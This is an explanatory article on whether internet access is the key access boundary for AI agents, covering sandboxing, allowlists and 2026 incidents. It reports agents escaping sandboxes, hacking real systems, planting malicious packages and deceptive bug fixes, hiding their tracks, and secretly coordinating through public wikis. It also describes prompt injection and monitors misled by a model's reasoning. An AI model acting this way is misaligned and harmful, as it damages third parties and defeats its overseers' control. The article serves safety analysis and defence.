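# Sandboxed versus networked AI agents: whether internet access is the access boundary that matters most

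## What a sandbox, network access and an access boundary are

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer), a browser or a database. Businesses use agents to write software, look things up and handle office work. Whoever sets up an agent chooses where it runs and what it can reach. It may run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside. Or it may have open internet access, which lets it send requests to any public address and receive the replies. Long before such agents existed, writers on AI safety discussed confining an AI to an isolated computer, or "boxing" it, and they expected a boxed system to be safer but less useful. Today the choice is an ordinary product setting, and people disagree about how much it matters.

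### How an agent acts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that takes a defined set of inputs and performs a task, such as writing a file or sending an email. The runtime, which is ordinary software around the model, gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text. If the text contains a request to use a tool (a tool call), the runtime carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its next reply. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps. Because the model only produces text, an agent can affect a computer only when the runtime carries out a call,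 so that step is a natural place for an engineer to put a limit.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug reported on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss faults in it. The agent makes a tool call for each step as it reads the report, searches the code, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, uses this same task to show what can go wrong. The bug report in the example includes a command that supposedly reproduces the error. When the agent runs it, the command sends the project's last commit message (the note a programmer attaches to a saved change) to an attacker's server. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker here only had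 to write a bug report, without breaking into any system.

### What a sandbox closes off

A sandbox usually contains an agent's tool calls but not the model itself. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this arrangement. The institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, runs its evaluation software, Inspect, outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends the tested model's commands into it. A "sandboxed" coding agent therefore runs its commands on an isolated machine while the model runs elsewhere, and some channel between the two has to stay open.

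UK AISI rates isolation on separate axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the agent from breaking out into the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls its communication with outside systems, including the internet. Engineers can set these independently, so an agent can run in a strongly isolated virtual machine and still browse the web. In the dispute over internet access, "sandboxed" means that the agent's network access is also blocked.

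Network isolation restricts egress, the traffic that leaves the agent's environment. Several settings lie between no egress and open internet access, including an allowlist, which limits the agent to specified outside addresses, and a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of public software so the agent does not have to go online for them. In the bug example, an agent without egress can still read the poisoned report if the developer pastes it in. It can also still run the command, but the request never leaves the machine.

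### The other access boundaries

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* uses the term "access boundaries" for controls of this kind. Anthropic mainly means technical barriers, such as virtual machines and egress controls. For comparing these barriers with other safeguards, it is more useful to define an access boundary broadly, as any technical or procedural limit on what an agent can read, change or contact. The network is one such boundary, and the coding agent in the example meets at least four more.

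One access boundary limits which files and private data the agent can read. If the project folder holds a copy of real customer records for testing, a planted command could make the agent send them out, which would be much worse than leaking a commit message. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can access only a folder that the user selects and one folder of settings. A shortcut inside the permitted folder may point to a file elsewhere, so the software has to work out where the shortcut leads before it checks whether that location is allowed.

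Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act in a system. An agent with internet access but no credentials can read public pages and use services that accept requests from anyone. With a key to the company's GitHub account, it can also publish its fix or delete the project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the cloud version of Codex keeps credentials from the agent. During a setup phase, the system has internet access and the user's secrets, and it installs the software the task needs. It then removes the secrets before the agent starts work. The agent works offline unless the user has chosen otherwise.

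Write permission determines whether an agent can change data or only read it. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can alter the live data. Write permission can also be limited to particular files or actions. By default, Codex can edit files in the project folder but not in the subfolder that holds the project's history, and Claude Cowork has a mode in which the agent can change files but not delete them.

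Human approval is the procedural boundary, which requires the agent to stop and ask for permission. OpenAI treats it as a separate layer from the sandbox. The sandbox limits what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask first. It is uncertain how much protection approval gives. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved roughly 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness, but Anthropic also reports that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. The company then added a sandbox with the network closed by default. This stricter technical limit meant it could let the agent mostly proceed without asking, and the number of requests fell by 84%.

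A connector is a tool that links an agent to an outside service such as email, a code host or a customer database. It may run outside the sandbox, in which case the agent can use it to change things on that service even if the agent's own commands have no network access. Saying "the network is off" is then misleading, because only the agent's shell is cut off.

In practice, people often change several access boundaries at once. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three tiers of access for coding agents: read-only access, editing and testing inside an isolated workspace, and full access, which needs human approval. The full-access tier includes network access, credentials, deployment commands and file deletion. Grouping these is a sensible way to handle risky actions, since any of them can have consequences beyond the sandbox, but it does little to show which makes the most difference.

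### The claim in dispute and three ways to test it

The claim at issue is that connecting an agent to the open internet extends its effect on the world more than any other change in its access would. An agent's effects can be direct or mediated. A direct effect is a change outside the sandbox that no person has to carry out or pass on, such as the leak in OpenAI's example. A mediated effect happens because a person reads the agent's output and acts on it, as when the developer installs the agent's fix.

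One objection is that a sandboxed agent can still have large effects on the world through people who take its advice or run its code.

Another objection is that if deployed agents are already online, people may no longer have to choose between sandboxed and networked agents.

These objections do not attack quite the same claim, because "most consequential" has at least three senses.

The *necessity* test identifies the effects that cannot happen without this access. The coding agent needs egress to send the commit message straight to the attacker's server, but it can put a security flaw into the fix without egress. The result depends on whether mediated effects count, since a person might be persuaded to carry the message out, so anyone who applies the test needs to say whether it includes them.

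*Difference* means how much the reachable effects change when only this access is switched on or off, while the model, task, files, credentials and approval rules stay the same. Moving an agent from the middle tier to the top tier of *Code as Agent Harness* would not test this, because the top tier adds credentials and deployment commands along with network access. There is also no reason to expect the same difference for an agent with an empty folder and no keys as for one that holds a customer database.

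*Sorting* is the test of whether the boundary still separates the agents and choices people face. Electricity shows why this needs a separate test. An agent can do nothing without electricity, so electricity does extremely well on necessity and difference. But every working agent has it, so checking for it would tell people nothing useful about a new product. Internet access could also become so common that it no longer separates agents, or it could keep separating them in some settings, such as safety testing, but not in others.

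To claim that internet access matters most in one of these senses, we have to apply the same test to credentials, private data, write permission and approval, and show that each matters less.

### An existing scale, and the agents it leaves out

A published scale for the power of agents might seem to settle the question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy. Efficacy, the relevant one here, is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. The rating combines how much the agent can change within its environment with how consequential that environment is for human life. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish three types of environment:

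- In a simulated environment, the agent works inside a strictly defined space with controlled boundaries, which its operators can often reset.
- In a mediated environment, the agent can influence the outside world, but only through people who interpret its output, decide or act.
- In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects without human mediation, and its actions may be irreversible.

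They combine these types with four levels of impact: observation only, constrained, intermediate and comprehensive. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in every environment. Constrained impact on a simulated environment scores E.1, and each step up in impact or towards a more consequential environment adds one point, up to E.5 for comprehensive control over a physical environment. Comprehensive control over a simulated environment therefore scores E.3, the same as constrained impact on a physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough heuristics and say that the relative weights may need adjusting.

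The coding agent's environment is hard to classify if the agent has internet access and a key to the company's GitHub account, and can publish its fix to a project whose updates other companies' servers install automatically. The environment is not mediated, because no person carries the change from the agent to those servers. It is not physical by the definition, because the agent touches no tangible object. It is not simulated, because the servers are doing real work for real customers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions, and the second program doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories either.

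Their rating of an actual agent shows the same problem. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools an E.3 because it acts "primarily via a mediated environment" but can shape the world more directly through calls to other software. ChatGPT-3.5 gets an E.2, partly because it cannot act online without a person. So they do count online action as a gain in efficacy, but none of their three types covers the direct part of it.

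One could stretch the physical type to include online agents, since a deleted database can be as hard to restore as a dented car. But the choice of environment type decides most of the dispute. At constrained impact, counting the coding agent's environment as simulated gives E.1, while counting it as physical gives E.3, on a scale that ends at five.

Other authors have proposed the missing category. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, argued against the roboticist Rodney Brooks that AI research did not need robots, because an agent without a body could work in "real-world software environments" such as operating systems and databases. Etzioni wanted cheap, convenient test beds and was not addressing risk, but the observation that software can be a real environment applies here too. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes digital agents, which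 change states of information, from physical agents, which act through a body. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) also treats digital agents as a separate class from embodied agents and from agents that mainly model and support a person. Irreversibility is not limited to agents with bodies. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) acknowledges that web agents also meet environments that change, hide part of their state or cannot be rolled back.

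A digital class would include both the networked coding agent and its sandboxed counterpart, because both work on digital states. But the sandboxed agent edits a private copy that the developer can throw away, while the networked one can alter a live system on which strangers depend. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the profile of a single underlying model may vary hugely with its environment and tools, which fits the view that access matters. However, their scale cannot separate the network's effect from that of the GitHub key.

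## How to establish what an agent can reach

Separating the effect of network access from the effect of a key requires knowing how much network access the agent actually has. Operators, the companies and people who run agents, usually describe that access with a label such as "sandboxed", "offline" or "read-only". In 2026, such labels turned out to be wrong at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in some cases this came to light months after the trouble had started.

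### Five degrees of network access

"Sandboxed" and "networked" are the ends of a scale, with at least three settings in between. Each setting depends on an assumption the operator may never have checked.

| Degree | What the agent can do | What the operator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No route out | Work with the files and software inside the sandbox | Every path to the outside is closed, including paths that nobody opened on purpose |
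| Package mirror | Install public software from an internal server | The server supplies packages and does nothing else for the agent |
| Allowlist | Exchange data with a few outside addresses | Nothing available at those addresses is open to misuse |
| Read-only web | Look at pages on any public site | Looking at a page never changes anything |
| Open access | Send any request to any public address | The agent keeps to its task and ignores instructions planted in what it reads |

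With no route out, the coding agent working on the GitHub bug can use only the software already on its machine. A package mirror lets it install a missing library. If the allowlist includes GitHub, it can fetch the bug report. Read-only web access lets it search any public forum for the error message, and open access lets it post a question there too.

The degrees of access are not a strict ranking by risk. An agent that can upload files to a single approved service may leak more data than one that can read any page on the web. Read-only access also sends data out, since every request passes some information to the server.

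### How the labels have proved wrong

The simplest failure is a test environment that is online when everyone involved believes it is offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that an outside company, Irregular, built for Anthropic. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the machines online, so the models could reach the internet without defeating the sandbox. Neither company knew this until Anthropic reviewed its records in July 2026. By then, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed.

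OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models escaped a test environment that allowed them only to install packages through a mirror. They reached the internet and then the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

An allowlist can fail even when the software enforces it correctly. Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own address, because the product cannot work without it. An outside party reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The software checked only where the data was going, and Anthropic's address was approved.

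Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function available at that address. To fix this, it added a check that lets a request through only if it carries the token issued to that Cowork session. The check has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Because one entry can grant many functions, the length of an allowlist is a poor measure of how strict it is. An operator who adds a code-hosting site so that an agent can read bug reports may also have let it publish there.

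On 4 September 2026, Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and colleagues reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on the public internet. Most of the activity was on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki with only 20 edits in the previous decade. Their best guess is that the agents were working inside OpenAI on timed tasks, usually a series of five questions to research online. The agents had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for a later one, so it helped to have an answer that another agent had already found. OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but blocked them from writing to it. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to trade answers and methods for getting around their restrictions.

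The agents first managed to post on DseWiki on 24 May. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, counts about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. A volunteer moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". The posts stopped on 22 June, then resumed briefly at the start of July.

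Willison thinks OpenAI relied on the convention that looking at a web page does not change it. Most sites follow this convention, but some old ones do not. If he is right, "read-only" was partly a claim about how every public website behaves, which no operator can guarantee.

OpenAI first said it could not respond to a report it had not reviewed, and disputed that the activity was hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. It soon confirmed the incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define standards for reporting unexpected behaviour by its systems. OpenAI had regarded the posts as another instance of a kind of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) that it had already documented.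 SiliconANGLE contrasts this with the Hugging Face case, which received a conventional security response and was promptly disclosed.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out. The Next Web concluded that the company's monitoring had missed the posts altogether. But the wiki's records show that visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting a day later. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI probably intervened. By then, the agents had already been posting for four weeks.

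Agents also reached sites other than DseWiki. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits by agents to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believed OpenAI operated had made unapproved edits to its wikis. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the edits were not on pages visible to general readers and that the foundation found no sign of compromised systems or data, though it said heavy automated traffic might have contributed to a partial outage in May.

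When an agent has open internet access, there is little risk of mislabelling what it can reach, but the assumption about its behaviour can still be wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online when UK AISI deliberately gave it internet access for a cybersecurity test.

### Checking the access before and during a run

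An operator can catch many of these problems by listing the agent's outbound routes, testing them, comparing the results with the agent's instructions, and then watching the traffic. The order matters because operators can't test a route they haven't listed.

The list has to include connectors and web search tools that run outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved Cowork's local connectors out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer, partly because some need to work with databases or other programs there. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user chooses to install. A connector hosted by another company is harder to vouch for, because that company can change how it works after the user has approved it.

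The list should also include exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the restrictions on each command, so a tired user's approval can let a command run without them. The operator also needs to know what functions each service the agent can contact offers, and what that service can contact in turn. A package mirror, for example, usually has its own internet connection so that it can fetch packages.

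Next, the operator tries to connect through each route from inside the sandbox, because the routes that are open may differ from those the configuration was meant to allow. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating all internet paths would have helped expose the problem in its tests sooner. It now asks the organisations that test its unreleased models to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

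A simple connection test finds connections that someone left open, but not an unknown flaw in a service the agent is allowed to use. To look for such flaws, Anthropic recommends having the model study the configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the model closely and run the exercise without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic suggests testing at length because an evaluation may run thousands of times, which can make a rare escape likely. The result is evidence only about the model tested, so a more capable model needs a new test.

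Read-only access is harder to test. An operator can check that the agent cannot change a website the operator owns, but DseWiki shows that this would establish little about other people's websites.

Anthropic also tells its partners to confirm that the assigned task can be solved. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, and they may go out of bounds in doing so.

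The operator then compares the test results with what the agent has been told. In the tests that Irregular built, the prompts gave Claude false information about its connection and did not specify which systems it could attack. Anthropic at first mostly blamed this mismatch, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also discounted considerable evidence that the internet they had reached was real.

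The wording is still easy to improve. Anthropic advises operators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first sentence applies even if the sandbox fails to block access. The second would then be false, and an agent that finds itself online may mistake real websites for part of a simulation.

Finally, the operator monitors outbound traffic while the agent works, in case the tests missed something. Anthropic has built an automated filter that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitoring during the task matters because a log read later may contain only a successful, authorised request.

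How much a monitor flags also depends on what it reads. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, itself a language model, over the records of Claude Mythos 5's break-in during the Irregular tests. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is a good reason to monitor the traffic itself as well as the agent's account of what it is doing.

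Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. The virtual machine that contains Claude Cowork also keeps out the security software that companies use to watch their employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's logs afterwards, but this is not live monitoring. Monitoring also depends on someone interpreting alerts correctly. Von Arx and colleagues' timeline includes an OpenAI security alert about unusual network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to evaluations and decided they did not need to stop the run.

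### Searching the records afterwards

An operator who did not watch an agent run has to reconstruct events from records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds of useful information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. Public data usually leaves out the most useful material, such as the agent's reasoning or its browser history. The DseWiki researchers, for example, could read what the agents had posted but not the reasoning behind it, which only OpenAI holds.

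Anthropic needed several attempts to find the incidents in its own records. On 23 July 2026 it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching, and within a day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January.

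Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That result is reassuring up to a point. No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so the result depends heavily on Claude's judgement. The search recovered every incident Anthropic already knew about, but earlier work had been able to find those, and any still missing are probably harder to spot. A search like this also comes too late to prevent harm. Anthropic discovered the January break-in about seven months after it happened.

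### Whether the failures weaken the claim

Internet access still matters even though "offline" agents keep turning out to be online. These failures discredit the labels, but the agents' effects depended on the access they actually had. Claude could break into other organisations' systems because its machine had a connection, whatever the prompt said. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. A company might prefer to blame a misconfiguration, but Anthropic's assessment also faults its models. An agent also cannot act directly on a stranger's server without some route to it. On the necessity test, then, these cases support the claim for direct effects.

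These cases are weaker evidence of how much difference internet access makes. People learned of them because something had gone wrong, and nobody writes a report about an agent that had an unintended connection and did nothing harmful with it. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs. That total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, so the result is not a rate of harm among connected agents. It does suggest that a possible route to the internet seldom led to a break-in, even in tests that asked the model to attack something.

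Cowork's allowlist was in force when the files left, and the leak depended on what the approved address would accept. On DseWiki, an agent with permission to read could also write because of how one old website worked. Describing internet access as simply on or off leaves out these details. When comparing network access with credentials or human approval, it makes more sense to ask which outside systems the agent can read from, send data to or change.

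The failures are strong evidence that the boundary is hard to hold, but they don't show that holding it is hopeless. In recent internal evaluations run inside its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no model that had broken through to forbidden outside resources. It found that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. Since the failures, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has announced more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access, and Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The companies would have little reason to do this if they thought a connection made no difference. But knowing that an agent is "sandboxed" helps someone judge its risk only if the operator has recently tested the sandbox with the model that will run in it.

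## What open internet access adds to an agent's effect on the world

In most of the failures described so far, agents reached the internet through a connection their operators did not know about or had not meant to allow. In July 2026, UK AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access while testing how well they could hack, then counted what they did with it. Its results and the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records are the strongest evidence that internet access is decisive, but they also show how much of the outcome depends on other factors.

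### The UK tests of July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent practises breaking into computers. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on the range. The agents worked inside virtual machines and could go online to download tools. UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally stop a model from helping with hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

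Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, which gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
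|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The gap between the models is wide, but the samples are small. The five other models had 44 runs in total, fewer than nine each on average. If their true incident rate were 5%, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no incidents in those runs.

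The most serious run lasted more than 30 hours. According to *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a Chaos Labs blog post summarising UK AISI's longer technical report, the incident began when Mythos 5 could not find a way into the simulated target and searched GitHub for names from the fictional setting. It found a real project that happened to contain one of them and concluded that two developers, who had nothing to do with the test, were part of the exercise.

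Mythos 5 then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. It hid malicious code in a plausible bug fix and submitted it to the project. It created fake identities to endorse the fix and put pressure on the maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the project. It sent messages and files to the developers, and planted instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them. When someone publicly warned that the fix contained malware, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

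The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It ended all the runs within an hour and has found no evidence of real-world harm. Chaos Labs says the last version of the malicious code relied on an address inside the range and would not have worked elsewhere, though earlier versions could have.

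### Break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

In Anthropic's own tests, the internet access was a mistake, and the agents got further than they did in the UK. Four Claude models broke into real systems in a total of seven runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in at least one run it deleted a user's account.
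- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's online application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
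- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found a password on another organisation's machine, used it to gain administrator access, and read one person's personal information.

Other developers have confirmed similar cases. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company's Muse Spark model had "exploited a security vulnerability" at another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the test.

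Models from three developers did much the same thing, so it is hard to attribute the break-ins to one company's training. But the cases are not fully independent, because Irregular, the outside testing company, was involved at all three developers, and both OpenAI's case and the Opus 4.7 runs began with a fictional company whose name closely matched a real company's.

### How a connection turns into an effect

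The most basic change is that an agent with open internet access can affect people beyond those who read its output, including anyone who runs a website, maintains public software or has a public email address. The operator cannot list these people beforehand or ask for their consent. In the UK tests, Mythos 5 settled on its targets through coincidences, including a term that appeared in both one developer's email address and the range's records.

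Open access can also let what an agent writes take effect without any person acting on it. If a sandboxed agent writes malicious code, somebody has to take that code out of the sandbox and run it. After Mythos 5 put its package on PyPI, the security company's scanner installed it automatically, as it routinely did with new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 had not known that the company existed. In the UK tests, according to Chaos Labs, material that Mythos 5 published ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's automatic service for updating software. GitHub designed those containers to run untrusted code in isolation, so this was less serious than it sounds.

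Posting the bug fix to the open-source project was a direct effect, since Mythos 5 did it alone, but the attack still needed the maintainer to accept the code before it could reach the project's users. Internet access therefore adds to an agent's effect partly by giving it many more people to try to persuade. A sandboxed agent can try to deceive its own user, whereas Mythos 5 could try to deceive strangers and invent other people who agreed with it.

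Speed is easier to overrate. No one could have approved each of the research model's 9,000 scans, and the malicious package had already reached 15 systems when PyPI's own security software removed it after about an hour. But each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the out-of-bounds activity in the UK went on over four days, so someone had time to step in. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that the agents got online in different ways at different organisations and says the common failure was "that they weren't being monitored".

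A better reason to treat internet access as special is that a connected agent can obtain access it did not start with. To publish on PyPI, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address. The email provider required a phone number, which cost money. Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. By the end of the run, it had gained access to the security company's database, although it had started without any credentials for that company.

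Agents also picked up tools as they worked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol connected its attack tools to the outside using public tunnelling services, which make programs on a private machine reachable from the internet. In all these cases, an open network weakened other access boundaries because the agent could look for ways around them. Other kinds of access less often weaken a network boundary. For example, a key to a GitHub account does little for an agent that can't reach GitHub.

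An operator can reset a sandbox after each run, but whatever an agent leaves on the internet stays there until someone finds it and the site's owner removes it. In one UK run, Mythos 5 created 145 code repositories and four organisations on GitHub, and UK AISI needed GitHub's help to clean up. When Opus 4.7 broke into its real target, it found accounts already there with names such as "ctf@example.com". CTF stands for "capture the flag", the type of exercise it was doing. Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left the accounts.

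Leftovers like these allowed agents in separate runs to work together. The agent that created the 145 repositories also published the token for its GitHub account. Agents in other runs, including one GPT-5.6 Sol agent, found the token, took over the account and used a shared repository as a message board. Sol's only out-of-bounds run appears to have relied on an account that Mythos 5 had set up, so Sol's 3% rate may overstate how often it would have gone out of bounds alone. The nine Mythos 5 runs were also not fully independent of one another.

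Agents can coordinate without the open internet, however, if they have a shared place to write, such as a package mirror. OpenAI's researchers said in August that the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach had spent weeks using the company's internal package manager as a message board to exchange exploits, credentials and assignments. After OpenAI deleted the board and revoked the credentials, the agents rebuilt it by another method.

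Open access also exposes the agent to more hostile instructions, because anyone who can publish a web page can try a prompt injection. The July incidents provide only indirect evidence of this. Agents in the UK tests used the accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, which suggests that they will act on text they find during a task. An offline agent can also encounter planted text, as with the pasted bug report. Browsing therefore mainly increases the number of people who can attempt the attack, and outbound access makes a successful attack more damaging.

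### Whether the connection caused the attacks

People who know the incidents well disagree about what caused them. Willison (2026) was surprised that UK AISI had used no network sandboxing. Given the open connection and the missing classifiers, Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. Chaos Labs also blames the set-up. The prompt defined which networks the agents were allowed to attack but did not explain how they were allowed to use the public internet, and nothing enforced the limits on attacks. Chaos Labs argues that technical controls have to enforce scope across all of an agent's tools, because a model can interpret a prompt in its own way.

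UK AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as the models improved. It had also thought it unnecessary to tell models with alignment training to leave strangers alone. By October, the institute was arguing in its account of its alignment investigation (2026) that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". On this view, internet access matters more as models become more capable.

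Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, puts more weight on the task. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Her point has considerable merit, since every agent in these incidents had instructions to break into something. Several UK runs also had a faulty prompt that wrongly put the intended entry route out of bounds, so the task looked impossible without breaking the rules. But UK AISI points out that some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

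The agents in Anthropic's three main incidents had open internet access but lacked ordinary safeguards, which would probably have stopped them early. Anthropic later ran the cyber classifiers from its released models on the records of these incidents. The classifiers would have blocked all three almost immediately, although this was partly because the prompts openly described a hacking exercise. When shown only the agents' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

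Safeguards designed for everyday agents performed less consistently. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks proposed actions before they run. Anthropic found that the classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The last figure may be low because the research model's run looked like a normal exercise, and Anthropic had told the classifier to allow normal exercises.

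### Different models with the same access

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, thinks this behaviour is a problem in the models themselves and is hard to remove. He notes that developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent it and still have not managed to. If disposition matters, different models with identical access should behave differently, and two sets of simulations allow that comparison.

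Anthropic built a hacking exercise on a simulated internet, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Another model simulated the environment by making up the result of each tool call, so nothing reached real systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) used a similar method with 100 scenarios in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, measuring how often a model delivered malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

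| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not included | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not included | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not included | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | not included | 0% |

Mythos 5 does by far the worst in both. The absolute rates are much less reliable. Mythos 5.1 scores 33% in one column and 0.3% in the other, partly because Anthropic counted a broader range of actions. Anthropic also warns that the model simulating the environment tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised Anthropic's figures. Newer models are not consistently safer, since GPT-6 Astra attacked far more often than the two older OpenAI models.

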